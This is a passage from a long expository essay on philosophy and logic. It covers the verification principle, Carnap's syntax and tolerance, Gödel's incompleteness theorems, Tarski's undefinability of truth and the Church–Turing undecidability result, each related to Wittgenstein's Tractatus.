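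This is a different limit from the one in the *Tractatus*. Wittgenstein asks whether a sentence can be built out of elementary propositions and doesn't explain how anyone would check them, while the Circle ties meaning to checking. They also disagreed about the value of what they excluded. Wittgenstein thought it was what mattered most. The positivists, as members of the Circle and their allies came to be called, allowed that metaphysical writing might be good poetry or express an interesting attitude to life, but they did not think it contained any knowledge.

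The new test needed an account of when checking counts as possible. In another note of 1929, Ramsey asks whether it means anything to say that the back of the moon is made of green cheese. He answers that it does only if our theory of the moon allows that we might go there or find out in some other way. Nobody saw the far side until a Soviet probe photographed it in 1959. On Ramsey's view, the sentence would have been meaningless if astronomers' theory had ruled out any way of finding out, which is hard to believe, since everyone understands it. In a selection that Fieser (2008) includes in a collection also called *Logical Positivism*, Schlick answered that the checking need only be logically possible.

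Scientific laws caused more trouble, because no number of observations can prove that all copper conducts electricity. The next piece might not. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a factual statement should instead be refutable. Ayer points out that this rule would let us say that there are no abominable snowmen, since finding one would refute the statement, but not that there are some, since no failed search proves that none exist. Most positivists settled for requiring that observations count to some degree for or against a statement, though nobody managed to define this exactly.

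A more basic objection is that the principle fails its own test. "Only tautologies and verifiable statements have meaning" does not look like a tautology, since denying it involves no contradiction, and observations have not confirmed it. If it is a claim about how people use the word "meaning", it is false, because plenty of people call metaphysical statements meaningful.

Wittgenstein had accepted a similar charge against his own sentences, comparing them at 6.54 to a ladder that the reader must throw away after climbing it. Ayer calls this "a vain attempt to have it both ways". If the principle is nonsense, it states nothing, so nobody can maintain that it is true. Ayer thinks the Circle was really adopting a convention, a decision to call only certain statements literally meaningful.

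A convention cannot be self-refuting, but it cannot be used to refute metaphysicians either. They can agree that their statements are unlike those of science and still think them true. Ayer admits that the conclusion that these statements are meaningless "does not follow unless one makes it follow". He defends the convention as useful because it stops us from treating the metaphysician as a superior kind of scientist, but concedes that it can keep people from seeing what is interesting in metaphysical questions. The original claim that nobody *can* say certain things has become a recommendation about what to count as saying something.

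### Carnap writes the form down

Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Circle, gave conventions a much larger role in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934). He wanted to show that logic consists of formal theories about linguistic symbols. In the definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, a theory is formal if it mentions only the kinds of symbols and their order, never their meaning. One formal rule might be that a numeral followed by a plus sign and another numeral is a number expression. Another might be that anyone who has written the sentences A and "if A then B" may write B.

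Wittgenstein had rejected rules of the second sort. He held that "laws of inference" are superfluous because the two propositions themselves show that one follows from the other (5.132). Carnap wrote the rules out, so anyone can check whether a given row of marks obeys them.

Carnap used the same approach on philosophical sentences. For example, he rewrote "Five is not a thing, but a number" as "'Five' is not a thing-word, but a number-word". The original sentence seems to report a deep truth about the nature of five, but Wittgenstein would have called it nonsense, as he did "1 is a number". Carnap's version is about a word, and we can settle it by looking up the rules for that word. Ramsey had made the same move from p to "p" eleven years earlier, but without an exact system of rules.

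The two sentences do not seem to mean the same thing. If English speakers had used "five" as the name of a planet, "five" would not have been a number-word, but five would still have been a number. Carnap could answer that a language *is* its rules, so these speakers would have a different language, and in ours "five" could not fail to be a number-word. But then the sentence about the word could not have been false either, and Wittgenstein would object that it says nothing. Carnap accepted sentences that are true by the rules alone. The disagreement is again about whether everything we say must be able to be false. Carnap had still stated the grammar and the rules of inference exactly, and Wittgenstein's defenders have to explain what else logical form includes.

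Carnap built two languages in detail. In Language I, one can say that some number up to a hundred has a certain property, but not that some number has it without giving an upper limit. Every sentence of Language I without free variables (letters like x that stand for no particular number) is provable or refutable. Language I suits mathematicians who accept only what they can construct. Language II does not require an upper limit and is strong enough for classical mathematics and physics.

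These languages support part of what Wittgenstein said and part of what Russell said. By coding signs as numbers, Carnap could describe much of Language I in Language I itself, including which rows of signs are its sentences. But he needed Language II to define what is provable in Language I, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tolerance, Metaphysics, and Meta-Ontology* explains. A sentence is provable if it has a proof, however long, and Language I cannot express that something exists without setting a limit on the search. So a language may be able to describe much of its own structure but need a richer language to describe the rest.

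Carnap did not think either language was the correct one. His *principle of tolerance* reads: "It is not our business to set up prohibitions, but to arrive at conventions." Anyone may build a logic, provided they state its rules clearly and do not argue for it on philosophical grounds. A dispute over whether mathematicians may speak of unbounded totalities then becomes a choice between Language I and Language II, which we make by comparing their uses. Carnap soon treated the demand for verification the same way. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37) he set out a series of languages for empirical science and left open which, if any, to adopt.

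Carnap replaced Wittgenstein's single limit of language with a separate limit for each language, and he allowed people who run into one language's limit to choose another.

The logician Kurt Gödel, who had attended the Circle's meetings, later objected that this freedom has a condition. If the rules of a language lead to a contradiction, every sentence in it becomes provable, including false ones about the weather. Gödel argued that before we call mathematics a mere convention, we therefore need a proof that its rules are consistent, and that such a proof takes mathematics stronger than the mathematics in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Carnap on the ground that the rules only have to *be* consistent, and nobody has to prove it beforehand. Carnap said that his consistency proof for Language II gave no absolute certainty, because he had carried it out in a richer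 language. If a contradiction turned up, he would change the rules. This is a sensible policy, and working mathematicians follow it, but we cannot decide by convention whether a set of rules is consistent.

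## Gödel and Tarski: what a formal system can say about itself, 1931 to 1936

Carnap could describe much of Language I in Language I because he used numbers to stand for signs, a method he took from Gödel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Gödel, then twenty-four, told Carnap in Vienna on 26 August 1930 what he had proved with this method, and he brought up the result on 7 September in a discussion at a conference in Königsberg.

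In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931), Gödel showed that the two most comprehensive formal systems of the time leave open even some questions about adding and multiplying whole numbers. The systems were *Principia Mathematica*, by Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, and the standard axioms of set theory. These systems formalized every method of proof then in use, so it had been natural to suppose that they could settle any mathematical question they could express.

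### Turning sentences into numbers

Take a language with three signs: 0, S and =. S means "the number after", so S0 is a name for one and SS0 is a name for two. Give 0 the code 1, S the code 2 and = the code 3. To code a whole string, write down the prime numbers in order, raise each to the code of the sign in that place, and multiply the results. For "S0=S0" this gives:

| Sign | S | 0 | = | S | 0 |
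|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Prime power | 2² = 4 | 3¹ = 3 | 5³ = 125 | 7² = 49 | 11¹ = 11 |

The product is 4 × 3 × 125 × 49 × 11 = 808,500. Repeated division recovers the string. The number can be divided by 2 exactly twice, so the first sign is S. It can be divided by 3 once, so the next sign is 0, and by 5 three times, so the third sign is =. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, so two different strings never have the same number.

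Gödel gave his seven fixed signs the odd numbers from 1 to 13 and used powers of primes greater than 13 for variables. In his system "0=0" takes sixteen signs when written out in full, and its code has more than a thousand digits. The argument requires only a definite rule for producing such numbers, so nobody has to work with them in practice.

Facts about strings now correspond to facts about numbers. A string begins with S exactly when its number is divisible by 4 but not by 8. This is true of 808,500 but not of 270, the code of "0=0". If we add multiplication and the ordinary logical words to the language, we can write the test as a formula: there is a y such that x = 4 × y, and there is no z such that x = 8 × z. A longer formula is true of exactly the codes of grammatical equations. It is true of 270 but not of 600, the code of the meaningless string "=0S".

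We can give proofs numbers too. Suppose that "0=0" is an axiom and that the only rule lets us put an S in front of both sides of an equation. Then "0=0" followed by "S0=S0" is a proof, and we can code it as 2²⁷⁰ × 3⁸⁰⁸⁵⁰⁰, where the exponents are the numbers of its two lines. "This number codes a proof of that string" is a complicated claim about factors, but it is still arithmetic. So is "some number codes a proof of that string", which means that the string is provable.

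According to the *Tractatus*, we can see from the signs, but cannot say, that a row of signs is a proposition or that one proposition follows from another. With Gödel's coding, a system that contains enough arithmetic has sentences that are true exactly when its own signs have these features. Carnap titled a section of *The Logical Syntax of Language* "The Syntax of I can be Formulated in I", and he regarded this result as a refutation of Wittgenstein. *Carnap's 1934 Objections to Wittgenstein's Say/show Distinction* (2012) notes that recent critics accuse him of seriously misreading the distinction, but defends him on the narrower ground that his counterexamples succeed against the distinction as he understood it.

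Wittgenstein could reply that arithmetic does not say anything, since he counted only contingent propositions as genuine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics* notes. The number 808,500 is necessarily divisible by 4, so a sentence stating this would not count. This reply is consistent, but it gives "This row of signs is an equation" the same status as "7 is a prime number". Anyone who thinks people can say that 7 is prime should accept that a language can describe much of its own grammar.

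He could also reply that the code represents signs but not their meaning. The coding so far lets arithmetic express that "S0" consists of two signs, but not that it stands for the number one. This is a better reply, and Tarski's theorem makes part of it precise.

### A sentence about its own number

Gödel next needed a sentence that concerns its own provability. The opening sketch in his paper works roughly like this. Imagine a numbered catalogue of every formula with one blank for a number. Suppose that formula 57 in the catalogue reads, "Filling formula ___ with its own number gives a sentence that has no proof." Now put 57 in the blank:

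"Filling formula 57 with its own number gives a sentence that has no proof."

To find the sentence this refers to, we put the number 57 into formula 57, and we get the sentence we started with. The number 57 is made up, but Gödel points out that one could work out the real number and write the sentence in full. He also denies that this is circular, because the sentence describes a definite formula by its place in a list, and that formula only afterwards turns out to be the sentence itself.

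The construction works because filling a blank with a numeral is mechanical, and so is the matching operation on code numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* explains. It also works for properties other than being unprovable. Write ⌜D⌝ for the code number of D. The *diagonal lemma* states that for every formula A(x) with one blank there is a sentence D such that the system proves

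D if and only if A(⌜D⌝).

If A(x) is "x is even", then D is equivalent to the claim that D's own number is even. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against saying that D "says of itself" that it is even. The lemma guarantees only that D and the claim about its number are true or false together, not that they mean the same thing. Gödel proved the case he needed, and Carnap apparently first found the general lemma in 1934.

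### The two incompleteness theorems

Let F be the formal system, and let A(x) be "no number codes a proof in F of the sentence with number x". The lemma then gives a sentence G such that F proves "G if and only if G has no proof in F".

Suppose F proves G. Then some number codes the proof, and a calculation in F verifies this, so F also proves that G has a proof. But F can derive from G that G has no proof, so F is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G.

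Now suppose that F proves the negation of G. Then F proves that some number codes a proof of G. If F is consistent, there is no such proof, and F can prove for each number separately that it does not code one. These results do not quite contradict each other, because a proof is finite and cannot go through every number. Gödel excluded this case by assuming that F has a property he called ω-consistency.

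J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by using a slightly different sentence. It amounts to "For every proof of this sentence there is a proof of its negation with a smaller number." With Rosser's improvement, the first incompleteness theorem needs three conditions:

- An algorithm can check which strings are axioms of F and which steps follow its rules.
- F contains a modest amount of arithmetic. Seven simple axioms about "the number after", addition and multiplication are enough.
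- F is consistent.

Under these conditions, there is a sentence in the language of F that F neither proves nor refutes.

The theorem fails if we drop any of its three conditions. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so it leaves none undecided. If we take all the truths of arithmetic as axioms, we get a complete system, but no algorithm can tell us which sentences are axioms. Some consistent systems with less arithmetic are complete. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication proves or disproves every sentence in its language, and Tarski later showed the same for elementary Euclidean geometry.

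If F is consistent, G has no proof in F, and G is equivalent to the claim that it has no such proof, so G is true. This directly shows that anyone who believes F is consistent has good reason to accept a sentence that F does not prove. Some philosophers later went further and used this step to argue that minds surpass machines.

The second theorem comes from carrying out part of this reasoning inside F. If F includes a little more arithmetic, it can prove "If F is consistent, then G." If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent F can't do. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. John von Neumann, who had heard Gödel at Königsberg, noticed this consequence himself and wrote to him about it in November 1930. Gödel's later objection to Carnap's conventions rests on the second theorem.

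A system's inability to prove its own consistency matters less than it may seem. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so such a proof should not reassure anyone who doubts the system. A proof from outside the system is also still possible. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that *Peano arithmetic*, the standard system for whole numbers, is consistent by using a form of induction that extends beyond the whole numbers. The mathematician David Hilbert had wanted consistency proofs that used only elementary, finite methods. Gödel did not think his theorem ruled these out, because there might be finite proofs that the system could not express.

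It is also hard to settle when a formula expresses the consistency of F. If F is consistent, Rosser's version of "provable" applies to exactly the same sentences as the ordinary version, but F can prove "F is consistent" when it is written using Rosser's version. Two formulas can therefore be true of the same numbers and still differ in what they express. This gives some support to the complaint that coding leaves meaning out. Here too, logicians could state what was missing, by giving further conditions that a formula must meet to count as expressing provability.

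### Tarski on truth

Alfred Tarski, a logician in Warsaw, published a long study of truth in Polish in 1933 and in German in 1935. He asked what a definition of truth for a given language would have to achieve, and answered that it must imply every sentence of this kind:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

Truth is easy to define for a small language. Tarski, in *Truth and Proof* (1969), imagines a language with exactly a thousand sentences, none of which contains the word "true". We can define truth for it with a list: a sentence is true if it is "snow is white" and snow is white, or if it is "grass is blue" and grass is blue, and so on. The definition contains all thousand sentences as parts, so it cannot be one of them and must belong to a larger language. Most languages have infinitely many sentences, too many to list. For these, Tarski defined truth for the simplest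 sentences and then explained how the truth of a compound sentence depends on its parts, much as truth tables do for "and" and "or".

He then asked whether a system could define truth for its own sentences. Assume F contains a formula Tr(x) that does this, so that for every sentence A, F proves "Tr(⌜A⌝) if and only if A".

1. Apply the diagonal lemma to "not Tr(x)". This gives a sentence L such that F proves "L if and only if not Tr(⌜L⌝)".
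2. By assumption, F also proves "Tr(⌜L⌝) if and only if L".
3. So F proves "L if and only if not L", which is a contradiction.

If F is consistent, then, it has no such formula. L is a version of the ancient liar paradox, "This sentence is false."

Gödel's sentence looks very similar but leads to no contradiction, because provability does not behave like truth. "A is true" is always equivalent to "A", but F does not in general prove "If A is provable, then A". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that F proves this only for sentences A that it already proves.

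Tarski's result gives a shorter proof of incompleteness. A formula of arithmetic can define the set of Gödel numbers of provable sentences, but no formula can define the set for true sentences, so the two sets differ. If every provable sentence is true, then some true sentences have no proof in the system. Unlike Gödel's proof, this one doesn't produce an example of such a sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel first came to incompleteness this way, while trying to prove part of mathematics consistent. He then worked hard to remove the concept of truth from the argument, because Neurath and others in Vienna thought that concept suspicious or even nonsensical.

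Within two years, Tarski changed his view of which languages allow a definition of truth. In 1933 his metalanguages covered individuals, classes of individuals, classes of those classes, and so on through every finite level. He concluded that nobody could correctly define truth for a language that already used all these levels. In the postscript to the German version he allowed levels above all the finite ones, which let him define truth for that language, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006). He still held that defining truth for a language requires a metalanguage of a higher level than the language itself.

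### Gödel, Tarski and proposition 7

People often mention Gödel and Wittgenstein together. In *Gödel, Wittgenstein, & the Limits of Knowledge*, an essay in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, McGranahan (2025) compares 4.12 and 4.121 of the *Tractatus* with the incompleteness theorems and finds that they "overlap somewhat". McGranahan concludes that "all of existence" is incomplete, arguing that the universe must be a consistent system if mathematics holds everywhere, and that Gödel proved that consistent systems are incomplete.

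The universe has no axioms or rules of proof, so Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not apply to it. The theorem might apply to a physicist's theory of the universe, if that theory were a formal system with enough arithmetic. Even then, the theory might settle every question about particles and leave open only questions about whole numbers.

McGranahan also illustrates Gödel's theorem with the liar sentence, treating it as a truth that nobody can prove. The liar sentence is not a truth, and by Tarski's argument any system that could express it would be inconsistent. Gödel avoided the paradox by replacing "false" with "unprovable". The essay misquotes 4.4611 of the *Tractatus* as saying that tautologies are nonsensical. Wittgenstein wrote that they are *not* nonsensical, and he treated them as a proper part of the symbolism. The silence of proposition 7 concerns attempts to say things that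 have no place in the symbolism.

Gödel's sentence also belongs to the symbolism, because F's rules of grammar accept it whether or not it has a proof. We can even write it as a clear statement in school algebra, that a particular polynomial equation has no whole-number solutions. Gödel's theorem and Matiyasevich's later work on such equations together imply that, for any suitable system, some statement of this kind is true but the system cannot prove it.

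Goodstein's theorem is a more natural example. It concerns sequences like the one that starts at 4. We write 4 as 2², replace every 2 with a 3, and subtract 1, which gives 26. We then write 26 in powers of 3 as 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2, replace every 3 with a 4, and subtract 1 again, which gives 41. The next number is 60, and the sequence keeps growing for an astronomically long time. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944, using methods stronger than Peano arithmetic, that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, although it can state it.

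Gödel's own unprovable sentences can also be decided in stronger systems. Gödel mentions adding a higher level of classes, a less artificial method than adding G as an axiom. This always decides the sentences he constructed for the lower levels, though the new system has an unprovable sentence of its own. His theorem therefore challenges Wittgenstein's remark at 6.5, that any question we can put has an answer, more than it supports proposition 7. It shows that we can put a question in a system's language that we cannot answer using the system's rules. The theorem is still compatible with 6.5 if "answered" means answered in some system or other.

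Tarski's theorem, which is about truth, comes closer to the *Tractatus*. McGranahan quotes the remark by Gödel that best supports the comparison. Gödel says that a language cannot fully describe itself, because "the concept of truth of sentences of A cannot be defined in A". Wittgenstein held that to represent logical form we would have to place ourselves outside logic. In both cases, it seems, we can use a language but would have to step outside it to explain fully how it relates to the world.

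Wittgenstein and Tarski both limit what a language can say about itself, but for different reasons. Wittgenstein thinks that a sentence about logical form would rule nothing out, since that form could not have been different. Tarski's theorem does not depend on this. The sentence "'Snow is white' is true" rules out a good deal, because snow might have been green. The problem arises only when one formula has to define truth for every sentence of its own language, including sentences about that formula. As in Tarski's example, arithmetic can define truth for any finite list of arithmetical sentences by using a longer sentence. Arithmetic can also describe grammar, which makes up much of what Wittgenstein thought unsayable.

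The difficulty of fixing what we mean by "number" is a possible place to look for the kinship with Wittgenstein. It is a serious problem about meaning, but it does not show that there is one fact that every language must leave unstated. F does not prove G, so adding the negation of G to F gives a consistent system. In this new system there is a "number" that codes a proof of G, but it is not 0, 1, or any other ordinary number. Structures in which this system holds contain extra "infinite" numbers that come after all the ordinary ones. So the axioms of F do not rule out the extra numbers, although we surely understand that they are not what we meant. We seem to grasp something that the axioms do not express, but we can still state it by saying that we meant the numbers we can reach from 0 in finitely many steps. A sceptic may ask what fixes the meaning of "finitely", and a formal system that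 defines it may have unintended interpretations too.

Tarski's theorem would set an absolute limit only if there were just one language, because then there would be no richer language in which to define truth. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, Tarski (1944) considers people who believe that there is only one "genuine" language, or that all genuine languages can be translated into each other. He admits that they could not accept his restriction, but says their reasons are not clear to him. Wittgenstein, who writes of *the* limits of language, seems to be one of these people. This connects him to Tarski, but the absolute limit comes from Wittgenstein's premise, not from the theorem. Russell had already cast doubt on that premise by suggesting a series of languages, and Tarski defined truth for one language after another by using a richer one.

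A defender of Wittgenstein may answer that all these languages are only parts of everyday language, which has nothing outside it. Tarski agrees that everyday language is universal in this sense. But we can apply the English word "true" to any English sentence, including sentences that contain the word. Tarski thought this was the problem, because it lets us construct the liar sentence and derive a contradiction. Wittgenstein had written at 5.5563 that the propositions of everyday language are in perfect logical order just as they are. If Tarski is right, the contradiction arises because we can say too much about English in English, and silence about the unsayable would not remove it.

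Tarski's limit also differs from Wittgenstein's in that we can state it without breaking it. Wittgenstein had to call the sentences that drew his limit nonsense. Tarski's theorem is about which formulas a system can prove, and Gödel's coding turns claims about provability into arithmetic. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that, if it is consistent, none of its formulas defines truth for its own sentences in Tarski's sense.

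## Church and Turing: whether logic can be calculated, 1913 to 1936 and after

Gödel's theorem of 1931 left open the possibility of an algorithm that determines whether a formal system proves any given sentence, refutes it or does neither. Wittgenstein had predicted such a method for pure logic in November 1913, when he wrote to Russell that "there is one Method of proving or disproving all logical" propositions, as Lampert (2019) reports in *Wittgenstein's Conjecture*. He had a diagram notation that worked for sentences built with "and", "or" and "not", and he was sure it must also work for "every" and "some".

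Wittgenstein explained why in another letter that year. We cannot tell whether "Meier is stupid" is true by looking at the sentence, because we have to know something about Meier. But he thought the truth of a logical proposition can be seen in the sign itself, if it is written in a suitable notation. He had not yet found a notation that covered identity, but had "NO doubt" that one was possible.

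The *Tractatus* keeps this idea. "One can calculate whether a proposition belongs to logic", Wittgenstein writes at 6.126, and at 6.1251 he says there can never be surprises in logic. Most of his remarks about what shows itself are hard to test, as Ramsey and Neurath complained. The remark at 6.126 is an exception because it implies that an algorithm can decide whether a proposition belongs to logic.

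### Truth tables and the operator N

Wittgenstein was right about propositions without "every" and "some", because a truth table always shows whether they are tautologies. He also treated the table itself as a way of writing the proposition (4.442). If we write the last column of "if p then q" sideways, we get (TTFT)(p, q). "Not p, or q" has the same last column, so in this notation it is the same sign. "p and not q" becomes (FFTF)(p, q), which differs from (TTFT)(p, q) in every place, so we can see that the two propositions contradict each other without using a rule of inference.

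He also wanted to build all these propositions with one operation, which he called N. N takes a list of propositions and gives a new one that is true exactly when everything on the list is false. Logicians call this *joint denial*.

| Written with N | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N(p) | not p |
| N(p, q) | neither p nor q |
| N(N(p, q)) | p or q |
| N(N(p), N(q)) | p and q |
| N(N(N(p), q)) | if p then q |

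At 5.501 Wittgenstein allows us to specify the list with a function instead of writing it out. The values of the function "x is red", for example, are all the propositions we get by replacing x with a name. Applying N to all of them gives "nothing is red", and applying N to that gives "something is red". To get "everything is red", we apply N to all the propositions of the form "x is not red". On this account "every" and "some" only abbreviate long lists, so we might expect truth tables to work for them too.

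Take "everything bears R to something", and read R as "loves". Suppose there are only two people, a and b. There are then four elementary propositions: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The whole sentence is

N(N(aRa, aRb), N(bRa, bRb)).

The inner parts mean that a loves nobody and that b loves nobody, and the outer N denies both. The truth table has 16 rows. The sentence is true in nine of them, because each person can love somebody in three ways (only a, only b, or both). With more names the table grows quickly:

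| Names | Elementary propositions | Rows | Rows in which the sentence is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 512 | 343 |
| 5 | 25 | 33,554,432 | 28,629,151 |

If there are infinitely many objects, there is no finite table at all.

A patient person could still finish any of the finite tables. The bigger problem is that the answer can depend on how many objects there are. One example is the sentence "If R is transitive, and everything bears R to something, then something bears R to itself." (R is transitive if, whenever x bears R to y and y bears R to z, x also bears R to z.) With two names, a and b, the sentence is true in all 16 rows. If a bears R to b, then b must bear R either to itself or to a, and in the second case transitivity makes a bear R to itself. The same holds for any finite number of objects, since a chain of R-steps must eventually return to an object it has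 already passed. But the sentence is false for the whole numbers if R means "less than", because every number is less than some other number and none is less than itself.

This sentence is therefore a tautology if there are finitely many objects, but not if there are infinitely many. Wittgenstein held that nobody can say how many objects there are and that logic must not prejudge the number. He could reply that the names in a fully analysed language show the number. But then we would have to survey the whole language to find out whether one sentence is a tautology, whereas at 6.113 he says that we can recognize the truth of a logical proposition from the symbol alone.

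### The proof of 1936

Logicians now avoid this dependence with a stricter notion. A formula is *valid* if it is true for every non-empty collection of objects, finite or infinite, and for every meaning of signs like R. The sentence about transitivity is not valid, because the whole numbers are a counterexample.

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that decides in finitely many steps whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. This is the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* describes the hopes and fears it raised. The logician Heinrich Behmann, lecturing in 1921, called such a method a "philosophers' stone" that might let mathematicians delegate the proving of theorems to labourers. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy did not expect anyone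 to find one and was glad, because with such a method "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end".

Alonzo Church at Princeton and Alan Turing at Cambridge independently proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Turing first had to define a method exactly. He described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of instructions, and he argued that such a machine can do anything a person can do by following rules without judgement. This claim connects an informal idea with an exact one, so it is not a theorem, but the rest of the proof is mathematics.

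In the form now usual in textbooks, the proof begins with programs that stop and programs that run forever. Suppose someone has written a program H that always correctly determines whether a given program would stop on a given input. We can use H to write another program, D:

1. D takes the text of any program P as its input.
2. D uses H to find out whether P would stop if we gave it its own text.
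3. If H's answer is "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "no", D stops.

When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H answers that it will stop, and stops if H answers that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists. Programs can take their own text as input; a program that counts words, for example, can count the words in its own text.

The next step connects programs with logic. For any machine and input, we can write a formula with roughly this meaning:

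"If the machine starts like this and always follows these instructions, then at some moment it stops."

The formula uses relation signs for "is the next moment after" and for what each square contains at each moment. One clause in its first half, that every moment has a next one, again has the form "everything bears R to something".

If the machine stops, we can turn the record of its run into a proof of the formula, step by step, so the formula is valid. If the machine never stops, its history is a counterexample, because the first half of the formula is true of it and the second half is false. The formula is therefore valid exactly when the machine stops. An algorithm for deciding validity would also decide which programs stop, which we have just seen no algorithm can do.

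Church used a different definition from Turing's of what an algorithm can compute, but the two are equivalent. His paper was barely two pages long. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel's 1931 theorem was already enough to establish the result, but nobody noted this in print until Martin Davis in 1965.

Wittgenstein had been prepared to give up his own notation for a better one, but the limit Church and Turing proved applies to every notation. Whatever the notation, he wanted us to rewrite a formula in it by fixed rules and then look for a certain pattern. A machine can do both steps, so together they would form the algorithm that cannot exist.

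### What can still be calculated

A machine can still list all the valid formulas. Gödel's *completeness* theorem, proved in 1929, shows that every valid formula of first-order logic has a proof. The theorem is about pure logic and is compatible with the incompleteness of arithmetic. A machine that goes through all possible proofs in order will eventually reach any valid formula. If a formula is not valid, the machine may search forever, and nobody watching it can tell whether a proof is still to come.

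A second machine could look for counterexamples with one object, then two, then three, and so on. It would find one for many formulas that are not valid, and if it did so for all of them, the two machines together could decide whether any given formula is valid. But the sentence about transitivity has no proof and no finite counterexample, so neither machine can settle it. We can settle it by thinking of "less than", but no algorithm finds a suitable infinite counterexample in every case where one is needed. Lampert points out that Wittgenstein had a different method in mind from either search, since he expected to rewrite each formula until its status became visible.

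Wittgenstein says at 6.125 that we can describe all the true logical propositions in advance, and he concludes that there can never be surprises in logic. If describing them in advance means giving rules that generate them, this can be done for first-order logic. But his conclusion does not follow, because a formula that has not appeared after a million years of listing may still be the next one listed.

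Many kinds of formula are decidable. Leopold Löwenheim found a method for formulas that contain only one-place predicates such as "is red" and "is round". With these two predicates there are four kinds of thing (red and round, red only, round only, neither), and a formula without a sign for identity can't distinguish two things of the same kind. Checking the formula with four names is therefore enough, which gives eight elementary propositions and a truth table of 256 rows. The same reasoning works for any number of such predicates.

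Ramsey also worked on the problem, and found a method for formulas that begin with one or more occurrences of "for every" and contain no other "every" or "some". He thought these formulas interesting because they express general laws. An example is "For every x and every y, if x loves y, then y loves x." Any counterexample involves at most two people, so we can decide whether the formula is valid by checking every possible case with one person and then with two. The formulas that describe Turing's machines include "for every moment there is a next one", which requires another object after each one, and we have no limit on the number of objects to check.

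Wittgenstein's conjecture was thus true of the logic he had worked through in detail. He had tried his notation on only the simplest sentences with "every" and "some", and the conjecture fails once sentences can combine both words with relations.

### What the theorem refutes

In a short handout, *The logic of the Tractatus and Church's theorem* (2007), Speaks presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If the logic of the *Tractatus* cannot express everything that ordinary logic expresses with "every", "some" and relations, it may be decidable, but it leaves out sentences that obviously make sense. If it can express all of this, then 6.126 is false.

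Robert Fogelin argued in 1976 that the notation is too weak. If we apply N twice to "x is red", the result might mean that something is red (deny that nothing is) or that everything is red (deny, for each thing, that it is not red). Wittgenstein supplies no sign to tell these apart, though he himself had criticised f(x_g), as a way of writing "everything is f", for this kind of ambiguity about scope. Peter Geach and Scott Soames answered that we can easily add a sign. If Nₓ means "for no x", then "something is red" is N Nₓ(x is red), and "everything is red" is Nₓ N(x is red). "Everything bears R to something" becomes Nₓ(Nᵧ(xRy)), meaning that there is no x for which there is no y that x bears R to, which has the same pattern as the expression for two names above.

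Soames also says Wittgenstein was describing how some truth-conditions arise from others, not laying down an exact notation. Weiss, in *Logic in the Tractatus* (2017), reports that work by these two, by Kai Wehmeier, and by Brian Rogers and Wehmeier (2012) has nearly settled the matter in their favour. Most specialists now think Wittgenstein intended his logic to express everything that first-order logic with identity can, and that it does, even though he used no sign for identity.

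Sundholm (1992), in *The General Form of the Operation in Wittgenstein's Tractatus*, thinks both sides are right. Fogelin is right that decidability is central to the book, and the added signs destroy decidability. But at 6.1232 Wittgenstein treats one of Russell's axioms, which has several layers of generality, as a proposition, so he must have meant his logic to include such sentences. Sundholm concludes that the *Tractatus* is inconsistent at this point.

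At 6.1203, Wittgenstein presents his diagrams as a method for recognizing tautologies only in "cases where no generality-sign occurs". Lampert argues that this restriction is not a retreat. Wittgenstein added the remark to his typescript on a separate sheet as late as 1919, and it only illustrates the method in an easy case. This seems right, since 6.126 has no such restriction. Lampert also separates the conjecture from the view that "every" and "some" abbreviate lists. Wittgenstein later gave up that view and called it his biggest mistake in the *Tractatus*, but Lampert finds that he never withdrew the conjecture, even after he came to know Turing.

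The simplest explanation is that Wittgenstein described an undecidable logic and believed it was decidable. Weiss points out that a competent logician could easily have made this mistake at the time, and warns against inferring what system Wittgenstein built from what he hoped it would do.

Weiss's own reconstruction makes the gap much wider. It also lets us specify a list for N by giving the first member and a rule for getting each member from the one before. For example, we can list "a is a parent of b", "a is a parent of a parent of b", and so on forever. Applying N twice to this list gives "a is an ancestor of b", which first-order logic cannot express if its only relation sign is the one for "parent".

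Weiss proves that if there are as many objects as whole numbers, then being a tautology in this system is *Π¹₁-complete* (read "pi-one-one complete"). A question is Π¹₁ if it has the form "Does every infinite list of whole numbers meet this condition?", where ordinary arithmetic can express the condition. Questions about tautologies take this form because each row of an infinite truth table is an endless list of trues and falses, and a tautology has to be true in every row. "Complete" means that these questions are as hard as any Π¹₁ question, since an algorithm can translate all the others into them. Even a machine that could look up the truth of every sentence of arithmetic could not always tell whether a proposition is a tautology. No machine could list all the tautologies either, so on this reconstruction 6.125 is also in doubt if describing them in advance means listing them.

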